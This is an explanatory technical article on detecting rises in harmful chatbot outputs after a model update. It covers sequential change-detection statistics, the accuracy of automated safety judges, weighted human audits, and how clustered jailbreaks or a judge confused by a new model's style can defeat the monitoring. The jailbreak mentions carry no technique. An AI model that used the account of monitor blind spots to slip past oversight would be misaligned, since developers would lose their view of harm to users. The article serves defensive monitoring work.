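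*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for when the developer doesn't know which kind of behaviour to score. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference between the two models. A second step checks that description on other prompts, without revealing which model wrote which answer. Both this method and Richter and colleagues' network use one set of data to form the hypothesis and another to test it.

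A paired test can't fully replace a canary, because logged prompts come from conversations with the old model. Users may write differently to the new model, and a harmful conversation can take many turns to develop. Turner and colleagues allow a developer to run the paired test first and carry its fortune over to the canary if the two studies share a null hypothesis. "No worse on last month's prompts" and "no worse on live traffic" are different hypotheses, so the developer can carry the fortune over only by testing the stronger claim that the update is no worse on either.

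## How do you catch a rise that begins weeks after the release?

Incidents can become more common long after an update. Users may share a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, or an engineer may edit the system prompt. An e-process that starts on release day and tests for a doubling in the incident rate will eventually detect a late doubling, but the later the doubling begins, the longer detection takes.

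### A clean record slows the alarm

Suppose the rate stays at 10 per 100,000 for the first ten days. The gambler loses money and typically ends up with about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> units. If the rate then doubles, the gambler has to win back these losses before making any progress towards 100. Reaching 100 takes about 914,000 further outputs, or just over nine days, compared with 119,000 if the rate had doubled at release. Each normal day adds about 19 hours to the delay, so after a normal month the alarm takes 25 days.

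The five-way split is delayed less, because the e-value for its bet on a 25% rise falls slowly while outputs are normal. If the doubling began after ten normal days, the split would detect it in about four and a half days. After a normal month, detection would take just over seven days, so the delay still grows with the time since release.

Restarting the fortune at 1 every morning would help catch a late rise, but the chances of a false alarm would add up, as they did with Wald's test. Two older procedures restart continually and account for the added risk of false alarms.

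### A new gambler before every output

E. S. Page published the first of them, the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954 as a way to inspect factory output. The second is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Shiryaev introduced it in 1961 and had in mind a change in the distant future, after many false alarms. Let e<sub>n</sub> be the factor by which output n multiplies a gambler's fortune, which is about 2 for an incident and 0.9999 for a harmless output. Both statistics start at zero and then follow

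- CUSUM: M<sub>n</sub> = e<sub>n</sub> × max(M<sub>n−1</sub>, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: M<sub>n</sub> = e<sub>n</sub> × (M<sub>n−1</sub> + 1)

In both cases, a new gambler with one unit arrives before each output and then makes the same bets as everyone else. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the gamblers' combined fortune, and the "+ 1" is the newcomer's stake. The CUSUM is the richest gambler's fortune. Because all the gamblers make the same bets, a newcomer can overtake the richest only on arrival, when the richest has less than one unit. In that case, the "max" selects the newcomer's one unit.

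On a logarithmic scale, the CUSUM is a running sum that resets to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a long normal period doesn't build up a negative total that a later rise would have to overcome. This is Wald's test with the lower boundary raised to the starting value, and a new test begins each time the ratio reaches that boundary.

The original procedures use a likelihood ratio between one known rate before the change and another after it. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) showed that the same methods work with e-processes in general, including those for data with no simple probability model. Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose results fluctuated too much from season to season for a standard model. They assumed only that no game's score difference exceeds 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or less to more than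 1. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

### Why the threshold limits how often false alarms occur

The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the developer raises the alarm when M reaches c, the average run length is at least c steps. The proof uses the defining property of an e-detector, which is that if nothing has changed, then for every stopping time τ

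E[M<sub>τ</sub>] ≤ E[τ]

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is the gamblers' total fortune, has this property. The gambler who arrives before output j plays only if monitoring is still running, which has probability P(τ ≥ j). At fair or unfavourable odds, a gambler who plays has an expected final fortune of at most one unit, so gambler j adds at most P(τ ≥ j) to the expected total. These probabilities sum to E[τ] over all j, so the expected total is at most E[τ]. The CUSUM also has the property because it is the richest gambler's fortune, which can't exceed the total.

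Now let τ be the moment when M first reaches c. At that moment M is at least c, so

c ≤ E[M<sub>τ</sub>] ≤ E[τ]

If there is some chance that M never reaches c, the average run length is infinite and the claim still holds. As before, the claim requires that the chance of the next output being an incident never exceeds the baseline rate. If incidents cluster, that chance can rise above the baseline, so an e-detector can still raise too many alarms on unchanged traffic.

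This is a weaker guarantee than the 1% limit. A monitor with an average run length of one year may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and the guarantee only limits how often that happens.

An average run length can also hide many early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule with an average run length of 4 that raises a false alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7. An e-detector with threshold c can't behave like this, because its chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/c, as Ramdas shows. The paper also shows that every rule with a slightly more general version of this guarantee is equivalent to some e-detector with threshold c. Because the average can hide early false alarms, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d.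 models* (2026) adds limits at fixed times to its requirement on the average run length.

A developer might accept a higher chance of a false alarm early on, since release day is a likely time for a rise. Ramdas describes a chart with an average run length of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation. If normally distributed data have shifted by one standard deviation from the start, the chart detects the shift on that observation 39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for any e-detector with a threshold of 100. But the chart is slightly slower to detect a shift later on.

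### How long the alarm takes

The usual measure of detection delay is the average delay in the worst case, over all possible starting times for the change and all possible data before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) traces this measure to Gary Lorden.

Shin and colleagues bound this delay by following a single gambler, the one who arrives just as the rate rises. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is at least this gambler's fortune, and the CUSUM is too. The alarm therefore comes no later than it would if this gambler had played alone, whatever happened earlier. If outputs after the rise are independent with a constant incident rate, the average delay is at most

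ln c / g + v / g² + 1

where g is the growth rate and v is the variance of ln e<sub>n</sub> after the rise. The first term is the familiar time to reach the threshold, and the other two allow for overshoot. The age of the model doesn't appear in the bound.

The developer doesn't need to know the size of the rise either. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the developer can run one for each of the five rises in the earlier split and average them. Shin and colleagues give a method for choosing the bets and prove a similar bound on the delay for any rise within a range set in advance. They also give a version that keeps adding bets on smaller rises over time, in case the range was wrong.

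### One false alarm a year

If the developer accepts one false alarm a year on average and counts every output as a step, the threshold is 36.5 million, the number of outputs graded in a year. A gambler who starts betting just as the rate doubles needs about 451,000 outputs, or 4.5 days, to turn one unit into 36.5 million.

If the developer instead treats each day as one step and multiplies the fortune by the whole day's factors at once, the threshold is only 365. The fortune takes 1.5 days to grow that much, but the alarm can only come at the end of a day, so the average delay is a little over two days.

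The threshold is so much lower because it has to match the number of units that gamblers stake in a year, which falls when fewer gamblers start. Two gamblers who start one output apart make the same bets except for one, so their fortunes are almost identical, and starting 100,000 of them a day hardly improves the chance of detecting a rise. The developer can start one new gambler each midnight and still check for an alarm after every output, because the proof depends only on how many gamblers have started.

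The next table compares these options. The calculations include overshoot and assume that the rate doubles at midnight, when the statistic is low. With daily starts, detection can take up to about eight hours longer if the rate rises at another time of day.

| Procedure | Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, new start and check at every output | 36,500,000 | 41,000 years | 4.3 days |
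| Shiryaev–Roberts, new start and check at every output | 36,500,000 | 1.3 years | 1.8 days |
| CUSUM, new start and check once a day | 365 | about 5 years | 2.2 days |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, new start once a day, check at every output | 365 | 1.3 years | 1.5 days |

The CUSUM in the first row is far too cautious because it counts only the richest gambler, so the near-copies raise the threshold without contributing anything. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds all the gamblers' fortunes together. Its total is usually around 10,000 units or more in normal times, so after a rise it needs to grow much less to reach the threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend it over the CUSUM when both use the guaranteed threshold, because it then never raises the alarm later.

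A developer who can calculate the CUSUM's actual false-alarm rate can lower its threshold. In the running example, a new start matters only when an incident arrives while the CUSUM is at its floor, which happens about three times a day. This lowers the threshold for one false alarm a year from 36.5 million to about 880, and the average delay to 1.6 days. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) also stresses that the two procedures need very different thresholds for the same false-alarm rate.

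The choice between the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less when their thresholds are set exactly. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports Moustakides's 1986 proof that no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM. It also reports a comparison in which the CUSUM detected early changes faster and Shiryaev–Roberts detected late ones faster.

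The calculation is easy for yes/no labels with a known baseline, but it can be badly wrong for other data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) simulates the scores of a safety classifier. A CUSUM with a tuned threshold detected shifts that affected only 4% of inputs, while a standard test for a change in distribution detected them only at 20%. When the scores had heavier tails, the CUSUM's false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run but stayed below 7% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Nobody has reconciled the two results. A threshold with a false-alarm guarantee doesn't require this kind of tuning.

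*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that for very long average run lengths, no method can have a delay much below the ratio of the run length's logarithm to the best growth rate. If each output counts as one step, this limit is 4.5 days, but three of the four procedures in the table take less than half that. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the limit leaves out a constant that becomes negligible only at much longer run lengths. With incidents this rare, the constant amounts to almost three days.

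When the size of the rise is unknown, the developer can use the five-way split with one new start a day and a threshold of 365. By the same simple formula, this would take about 1.9 days to detect a doubling and 26 days to detect a 25% rise. A developer that checks after every output would catch a fivefold rise within about nine hours, whatever the time of day.

Using a day as the step is convenient only if the developer grades about the same number of outputs every day. For irregular schedules, Ramdas gives a version in which the developer counts batches of graded outputs instead of days, so a week without grading uses up none of the false-alarm allowance.

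### What it costs to keep the 1% limit

A developer may still prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm, and Ramdas's bound does this for a fixed period. With daily starts and a threshold of 365, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 8%. Raising the threshold to 36,500 limits the chance to 1% over a whole year, but increases the time a gambler needs to detect a doubling from 1.5 days to 2.7. The extra delay seems worth accepting for a model that the developer expects to replace within the year.

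To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% forever, the gamblers' stakes must add up to no more than one unit, so later gamblers have to start with less. For example, the gambler who arrives on day s could start with 1/(s(s + 1)) units. The combined fortune is then an e-process with the usual threshold of 100, but a gambler with a smaller stake takes longer to reach it. If the rate doubles after ten days, the alarm takes about 2.5 days to sound. If it doubles after a year, the alarm takes 4.2 days, and after ten years, 5.4 days.

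The detection delay grows slowly but without limit. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that this is unavoidable. If a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and must reliably detect a change that occurs at any time up to some horizon, its delay has to grow with the logarithm of that horizon. Keeping the delay short during permanent monitoring therefore requires accepting an occasional false alarm.

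### Learning the baseline from the stream

All these monitors need a baseline rate. If the developer doesn't have a reliable one, the new model's early outputs can serve as the baseline, as long as the rate was normal then.

The simplest approach is to start one confidence sequence at release and raise the alarm once it has ruled out every constant rate of harmful outputs. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, show that this method detects late changes slowly. Each interval estimates the average rate since release, so months of normal outputs dilute the recent ones, and the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

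One solution is to add a second confidence sequence at each step, starting with the newest output and working backwards, so that older outputs don't dilute the recent ones. The alarm goes off when the forward and backward intervals no longer overlap. The bound on the delay no longer grows with the age of the model, and the average run length (the expected number of steps before a false alarm) is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The point where the two sequences are furthest apart also gives an estimate of when the change began, which should help engineers look for a cause. To detect only increases in harm, the developer can compare the upper limit of the forward sequence with the lower limits of the backward ones.

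Backward confidence sequences generally require independent observations. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) remove this restriction by starting a new forward confidence sequence at every step and raising the alarm when no single rate lies in all of them. This also doubles the guaranteed average run length, to 1/α, while keeping the same bound on detection delay.

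Saha and Ramdas's non-partitioned e-detectors are faster still. "Non-partitioned" means that the developer doesn't have to divide the possible rates into normal and raised ones. For every possible constant rate, the method keeps a separate Shiryaev–Roberts total for gamblers who bet against that rate. It raises the alarm when even the smallest total reaches c, which means that no constant rate fits the data well. In simulations with normally distributed data, an average run length of at least 1,000 and a change after 500 observations, the method took an average of 17 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while repeated confidence sequences took 28. For a shift of two standard deviations, the averages were 5.2 and 6.3.

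The exact method has to track every starting time, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. This is trivial with one start a day but would be prohibitive with 100,000.

None of these methods can detect a rise present from the start, so the developer still has to compare the new model with the old one at release. Saha and Ramdas prove that changes soon after the start are also undetectable under a strict enough limit on the chance of a false alarm. Having to learn the baseline also delays the detection of later rises. If the rate of harmful outputs doubles after a normal month, Saha and Ramdas's approximation, with daily starts and a threshold of 365, gives a delay of about four days, compared with 1.5 days when the developer knows the baseline.

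## What if the judge makes mistakes?

The tests so far take the judge's labels as correct, but real judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If r is the incident rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the judge flags a share

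p = s × r + f × (1 − r)

of all outputs. The judge imagined at the start, with a sensitivity of 90% and one false flag per 1,000 harmless outputs, flags 109 outputs per 100,000 at the baseline rate. If the incident rate doubles, it flags 118, because only the 9 correct flags double. Incidents have doubled, but the number on the dashboard has risen by only 8%.

### False flags cost more than misses

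If the judge's error rates stay constant, the developer can still run a valid test by taking 109 as the baseline and betting on a rise to 118. The 1% limit on false alarms still holds. But detecting such a small rise takes about 1.27 million outputs, or nearly 13 days of grading. The five-way split doesn't help, because even its smallest bet loses over time when the rise is below 12%.

The next table shows how each kind of error affects the detection of a doubling, ignoring overshoot.

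| Sensitivity | False flags per 100,000 harmless outputs | Flags per 100,000 outputs, before and after | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 and 20 | 119,000 |
| 90% | 0 | 9 and 18 | 132,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 and 10 | 238,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 and 28 | 248,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 110 and 120 | 1,044,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 109 and 118 | 1,274,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,009 and 1,018 | 11,600,000 |

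If the judge misses half of all incidents, the test needs only twice as many outputs, because a doubling of the incident rate still doubles the rate of incidents the judge catches. False flags increase the number of outputs needed much more, and catching every incident offsets little of that increase.

Pinterest uses an LLM judge to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest writes the judge's prompt to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. OpenAI instead accepts some false positives to get useful sensitivity. That makes sense for finding people in distress, but it's a poor choice for detecting a change in a rate.

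### How accurate are the judges?

Four recent papers compare automated judges with human labels. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, applied eight evaluators to 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) covers 596 responses, and *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio models, checks its own judge on 500. The percentages below are calculated from the papers' published counts and scores.

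| Judge | Test | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 94% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 27% | 4.5% |
| WildGuard | Eiras and colleagues | 98% | 12% |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 88% | 22% |
| HarmBench classifier | *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* | 97% | 16% |
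| Qwen2.5-3B | *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* | 6% | 1% |
| Language-model judge | *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% |

These false-positive rates would make monitoring hopeless, but they probably overstate the problem. The test prompts mostly ask for something harmful, so even the harmless answers discuss bombs or fraud. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such answers. Many of the judges are also small or several years old. The variation between tests is more worrying. The HarmBench classifier catches 56%, 88% or 97% of harmful outputs depending on the test, so a developer can't take a judge's error rates from somebody else's benchmark.

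A judge trained for the task does better. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored individual conversations. They caught nearly all harmful ones using a classifier trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% using Llama Guard on a different dataset.

The human labels are uncertain too. Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers to people in distress were acceptable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

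### Errors that depend on the model

Some judge errors affect the old and new models equally. With these errors, the judge in a canary release still flags both models at the same rate whenever their incident rates are the same, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds and the test just takes longer to detect a rise. With outputs split evenly between the models and the judge from the running example, detecting a doubling of the incident rate takes about 5.2 million graded outputs instead of 542,000.

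Errors that differ between the models are more dangerous, because collecting more data doesn't remove them. Suppose an update changes only the model's style, and the judge now wrongly flags 1.1 in 1,000 harmless outputs instead of 1. The flagged rate rises from 109 to 119 per 100,000, slightly more than it would if incidents had doubled, and the developer eventually gets an alarm about a harmless update. If the false-positive rate instead falls to 0.9 in 1,000, the flagged rate is 108 even after incidents double, and the developer will almost certainly never get an alarm. Running both models at once, even on the same prompts, doesn't prevent either mistake.

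Style alone can cause changes much larger than this. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the responses in their test as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators gave almost exactly the same labels as before. But when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%, and WildGuard missed 12% instead of 2%. Llama Guard instead flagged more of the harmless ones, 18% compared with 12%. These percentages are rough because the test had only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, but style clearly affects the three judges differently.

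Wan and colleagues found that which of two models looks worse can depend on the judge. Under the same attack, human labelers rated 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's as harmful, a difference well within chance. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. An update that taught a model to explain its refusals more fully could therefore set off a false alarm.

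Replacing the judge during monitoring creates the same problem. If the new judge wrongly flags 1.2 harmless outputs in 1,000, the flagged rate rises from 109 to 129 although the chatbot hasn't changed. A new prompt or cut-off counts as a new judge. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 3, 4.6% of them counted as harmful, compared with 1.3% with a cut-off of 5. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges on human rights, one judge missed at least 14 violations for every false flag. Adding examples to its prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one.

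Before switching judges, the developer can re-grade stored outputs from the baseline period with the new judge and calculate a new baseline. The gambler keeps the fortune earned so far and bets against the new baseline from then on. In a canary comparison, the developer only needs to switch judges for both models at the same time, provided the new judge treats the two models alike. Fiedler points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that a new judge can grade the outputs people have already labelled, so measuring its errors takes no new human labelling. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a permanent set of expert-labelled examples that Pinterest keeps for such comparisons.

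### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the flagged rate to get the incident rate:

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

With 118 flags per 100,000, the formula gives 20 incidents. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

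The formula gives a better estimate, but it adds no evidence, so detecting a doubling still takes 1.27 million outputs. It also requires a precise value for f. If the developer believes the judge wrongly flags 95 harmless outputs per 100,000 when the true figure is 100, the formula gives an estimate of 15.6 incidents per 100,000 when the rate is at its normal level of 10. To measure f to within 5 per 100,000, people would have to label about 1.5 million harmless outputs.

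The correction can also make a comparison worse if the developer measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to the other. Fiedler shows this with exam questions, not harmful outputs. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw labels from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 and 22 points. The confidence intervals excluded the true difference every time. The shared error rates were wrong because both judges graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's. Fiedler recommends labelling outputs from each model separately. Similar error rates in a small sample don't justify sharing the correction. In mathematics, the judges looked about equally accurate on both models, but the shared correction still produced a false difference.

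If a judge flags no failures, its results alone can't be corrected to estimate the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a production transaction system that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures, and the true rate could not be known without independent human labels.

Pinterest normally reports its judge's raw figures. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the running example, the judge's false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of its flagged rate, far past the first limit.

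### Human audits

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample and run the e-process on their labels alone, so that the judge's errors don't matter. But detecting a doubling would take 119,000 human labels, or about four months at 1,000 a day.

Reviewers can do much better by concentrating on suspicious outputs. For example, the developer could

- let the judge grade 100,000 outputs a day
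- have people review every flagged output and a random 1 in 100 of the rest, about 1,100 a day in total
- count each harmful output they confirm as 1 if the judge had flagged it and as 100 if it hadn't

Each confirmed incident is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of review. At the baseline rate, reviewers confirm an average of nine flagged incidents a day, each with a weight of 1. They also find an unflagged incident once every 100 days on average, and its weight of 100 adds an average of one a day. The weighted count therefore averages ten a day, which is the true average number of incidents. The two averages match whatever the judge's error rates are.

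The gambler can bet on the weighted count v, which is 0, 1 or 100 for each output. Each output then multiplies the fortune by 1 + λ(v − p<sub>0</sub>). The expected value of v is the true incident rate, so the false-alarm guarantee covers real incidents instead of flags, even if the new model's style confuses the judge. With the best choice of λ, detecting a doubling of the incident rate takes about 173,000 outputs, or less than two days. It requires about 1,900 human labels, compared with 119,000 labels for purely random audits.

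This works well because the judge still catches 90% of incidents. If the new model's style lowers the judge's sensitivity to 40% while incidents double, reviewers confirm only eight flagged incidents a day, fewer than before the update. The remaining evidence of an increase comes from the audits of unflagged outputs, which find an incident about once every eight days. Even with the best bet, detection takes 43 days and nearly 48,000 human labels. Without those audits, the developer would probably never get an alarm.

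A judge that gives scores allows finer weighting, because reviewers can check near misses more often than outputs that are obviously harmless. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes an early version that YouTube used to estimate the share of videos breaking its rules. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a daily sample in which each item's probability of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score. They keep every probability above zero, because weighting can't correct for items that could never be selected. If the risk scores get worse, the estimates become noisier but not biased.

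In Pinterest's system, however, a language model labels the sampled items, so the weights correct for the sampling but not for labelling errors. Experts check a further sample, which Dobi and colleagues draw with the same weights because errors may be more common on risky or popular content. After an alert, they run the labelling again and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting the rise as real. This helps to weed out false alarms, but if the judge's errors hide a rise, there is no alert to trigger these checks.

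### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human labels with many from the judge, but it keeps the human sample random. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use it for continuous monitoring. At each step, they estimate the harmful share as

η × (share flagged among unreviewed outputs) + (share harmful among reviewed outputs) − η × (share flagged among reviewed outputs)

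On average, the judge flags the same share of both groups and the two terms with η cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy. If the reviewed sample happens to contain unusually many harmful outputs, a good judge flags unusually many outputs in that sample, and the last term removes part of the excess from the estimate.

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and at zero it ignores the judge completely. The best value is

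η = Cov(human label, judge label) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge label))

where n is the number of reviewed outputs at each step and N the number of unreviewed ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. Choosing η after seeing the current step's labels would break the guarantee, just as choosing a bet in hindsight does.

They then average the estimates over time and subtract a margin w<sub>t</sub> to get a lower bound L<sub>t</sub> on the average rate so far. The bound is a confidence sequence, and its margin depends on

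V<sub>t</sub> = the sum of (each step's estimate − the average of the earlier estimates)²

Less noisy estimates give a smaller V<sub>t</sub>, a narrower margin and an earlier alarm. The alarm works as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with the same limit on false alarms. That limit holds however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the reviewed outputs are a fair sample.

The drawback is that an estimate can now fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, and the margin has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that if the judge's labels give too little information about the human ones, this drawback outweighs the benefit and the alarm comes later than with human labels alone.

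In their language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered exam-style questions, and "risk" meant its share of wrong answers. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 graded only by a second language model. The questions became harder from step 200, and the risk crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used only the labelled answers.

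The delay fell by only 12%, from 250 steps to 220, and the monitor needed about 30 fewer true labels but used about 7,500 labels from the second model. With a better judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at around step 450, which shortens the delay by about a third. The false-alarm limit was 25%, much looser than the 1% in the running example, and wrong answers to exam questions are far more common than incidents.

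For rare harms, the gain would probably be even smaller. At best, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For the judge in the running example, that reduction is 7% at the baseline rate and 14% if the rate doubles, before subtracting the loss from the wider range. If the judge wrongly flagged only 10 of every 100,000 harmless outputs instead of 100, the reduction would be 43% at the baseline rate. Until a judge is that accurate, the developer gains much more from reviewing suspicious outputs.

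### Monitoring without new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no human labels from live traffic. Their method is meant for predictions such as medical diagnoses and credit scores, where the truth emerges only later. They train a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be on each input. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones with few false flags. On live data, they measure the share of cases with predicted error above the cut-off and subtract the share of false flags in the labelled data. They then compare the result with the old rate of large errors, again as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

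The guarantee depends on one assumption, that false flags are on average no more common in live traffic than in the labelled data. Misses can't cause a false alarm because they only lower the count. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic tests, though they don't claim that it always holds exactly.

Their results were good considering how inaccurate the second model was. On four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, they detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of their alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's method detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the two methods' detection rates were 48% and 1%, respectively.

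In these experiments, the inputs changed while the monitored model stayed the same. A model update changes the outputs themselves, so the assumption is much harder to defend. An increase from 1 to 1.1 false flags per 1,000 harmless outputs would violate it, and the developer could detect this only by labelling some of the new model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption by requiring at least one human label at every step. In their image experiment, both methods that used labels raised an alarm, but a more recent label-free method had not raised one by the end.

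### Labels that arrive late

Reviewers may return labels out of order, which matters if harmful outputs come back first, for example because reviewers report them immediately and label the rest later. In a bet that the rate of harmful outputs has doubled, seven incidents turn one unit into about 128 if the harmless outputs between them are still unlabeled. At the baseline rate, that would cause a false alarm within a day.

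The developer can prevent this by adding outputs to the record in the order the model produced them, each only after all earlier labels have arrived. If a few late labels delay the rest, the developer can count those outputs as harmless until their labels arrive. A harmful label can only increase the fortune, so the provisional fortune is never higher than the final one and the 1% limit still holds. Waiting for labels does delay the alarm. If reviewers take three days, the weighted audit detects a doubling after nearly five days instead of two.

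## When do the false-alarm guarantees fail on live traffic?

Every false-alarm limit for a known baseline depends on the earlier condition that r<sub>n</sub>, the probability that output n is an incident given everything before it, never exceeds the baseline rate p<sub>0</sub>.

If the condition fails, it is often possible to calculate how much the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises. Output n multiplies the expected fortune by 1 + λ(r<sub>n</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>). Dividing the fortune by the product of these factors makes it a fair game again, so if the product never exceeds C, the chance of a false alarm is at most C times 1%. For a bet on a doubling, the product is about e<sup>S</sup> as long as r<sub>n</sub> stays small, where S is the expected number of incidents minus the number expected at the baseline rate. A surplus of one expected incident raises the limit from 1% to about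 2.7%.

### One persistent user

Suppose that on the morning of the release, one user finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and sends it seven times. The chance of the first incident was 10 in 100,000, but once it has happened, the chance that this user's next output is also an incident is close to 100%. Each incident doubles the money of a gambler who bets that the incident rate has doubled, so seven in a row turn one unit into 128 and raise the alarm. Any seven incidents among the first 2,400 graded outputs, or about 35 minutes of grading, are enough, even if other outputs come between them. If incidents were independent and the rate normal, the chance of seven or more in that many outputs would be less than one in 100 million.

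The same user might have got the same seven outputs from the old model, in which case the update did nothing wrong.

A burst of incidents is less likely to cause a false alarm later on, because the value of an e-process falls while traffic is normal. After one typical day it takes 12 incidents in a row to raise the alarm, and after ten days it takes 51. E-detectors lack this protection because they keep starting new e-processes. If one starts each midnight and the threshold is 365, nine incidents in a row just after midnight raise the alarm, however long the model has been in use.

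Random sampling can make it unlikely that one user contributes several harmful outputs to the record. If the judge grades a random one in 100 outputs, a user with seven harmful outputs has a 0.2% chance of contributing two or more. This works only if the developer samples individual outputs, because a single sampled conversation could contain all seven.

Sampling doesn't break up very large clusters, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the items labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious (141,258 of 688,418). The most prolific account produced 22,447, so a one-in-100 sample would still contain more than 200 of its items. A few heavy chatbot users could dominate a count of rare incidents in the same way, although people using a chatbot differ from agents posting to each other.

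### Crowds

A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, can spread to thousands of people within hours. When that happens, no single user stands out, and sampling gives no protection.

User demand can change within days, as it did with Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the chatbot's X account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared Grok-made pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, of which at least 41%, by a conservative estimate, were sexualised images of women. An alarm during such a surge in requests would correctly indicate that users were seeing more harmful outputs, but if the developer had updated the model that week, the alarm couldn't show whether the update was the cause.

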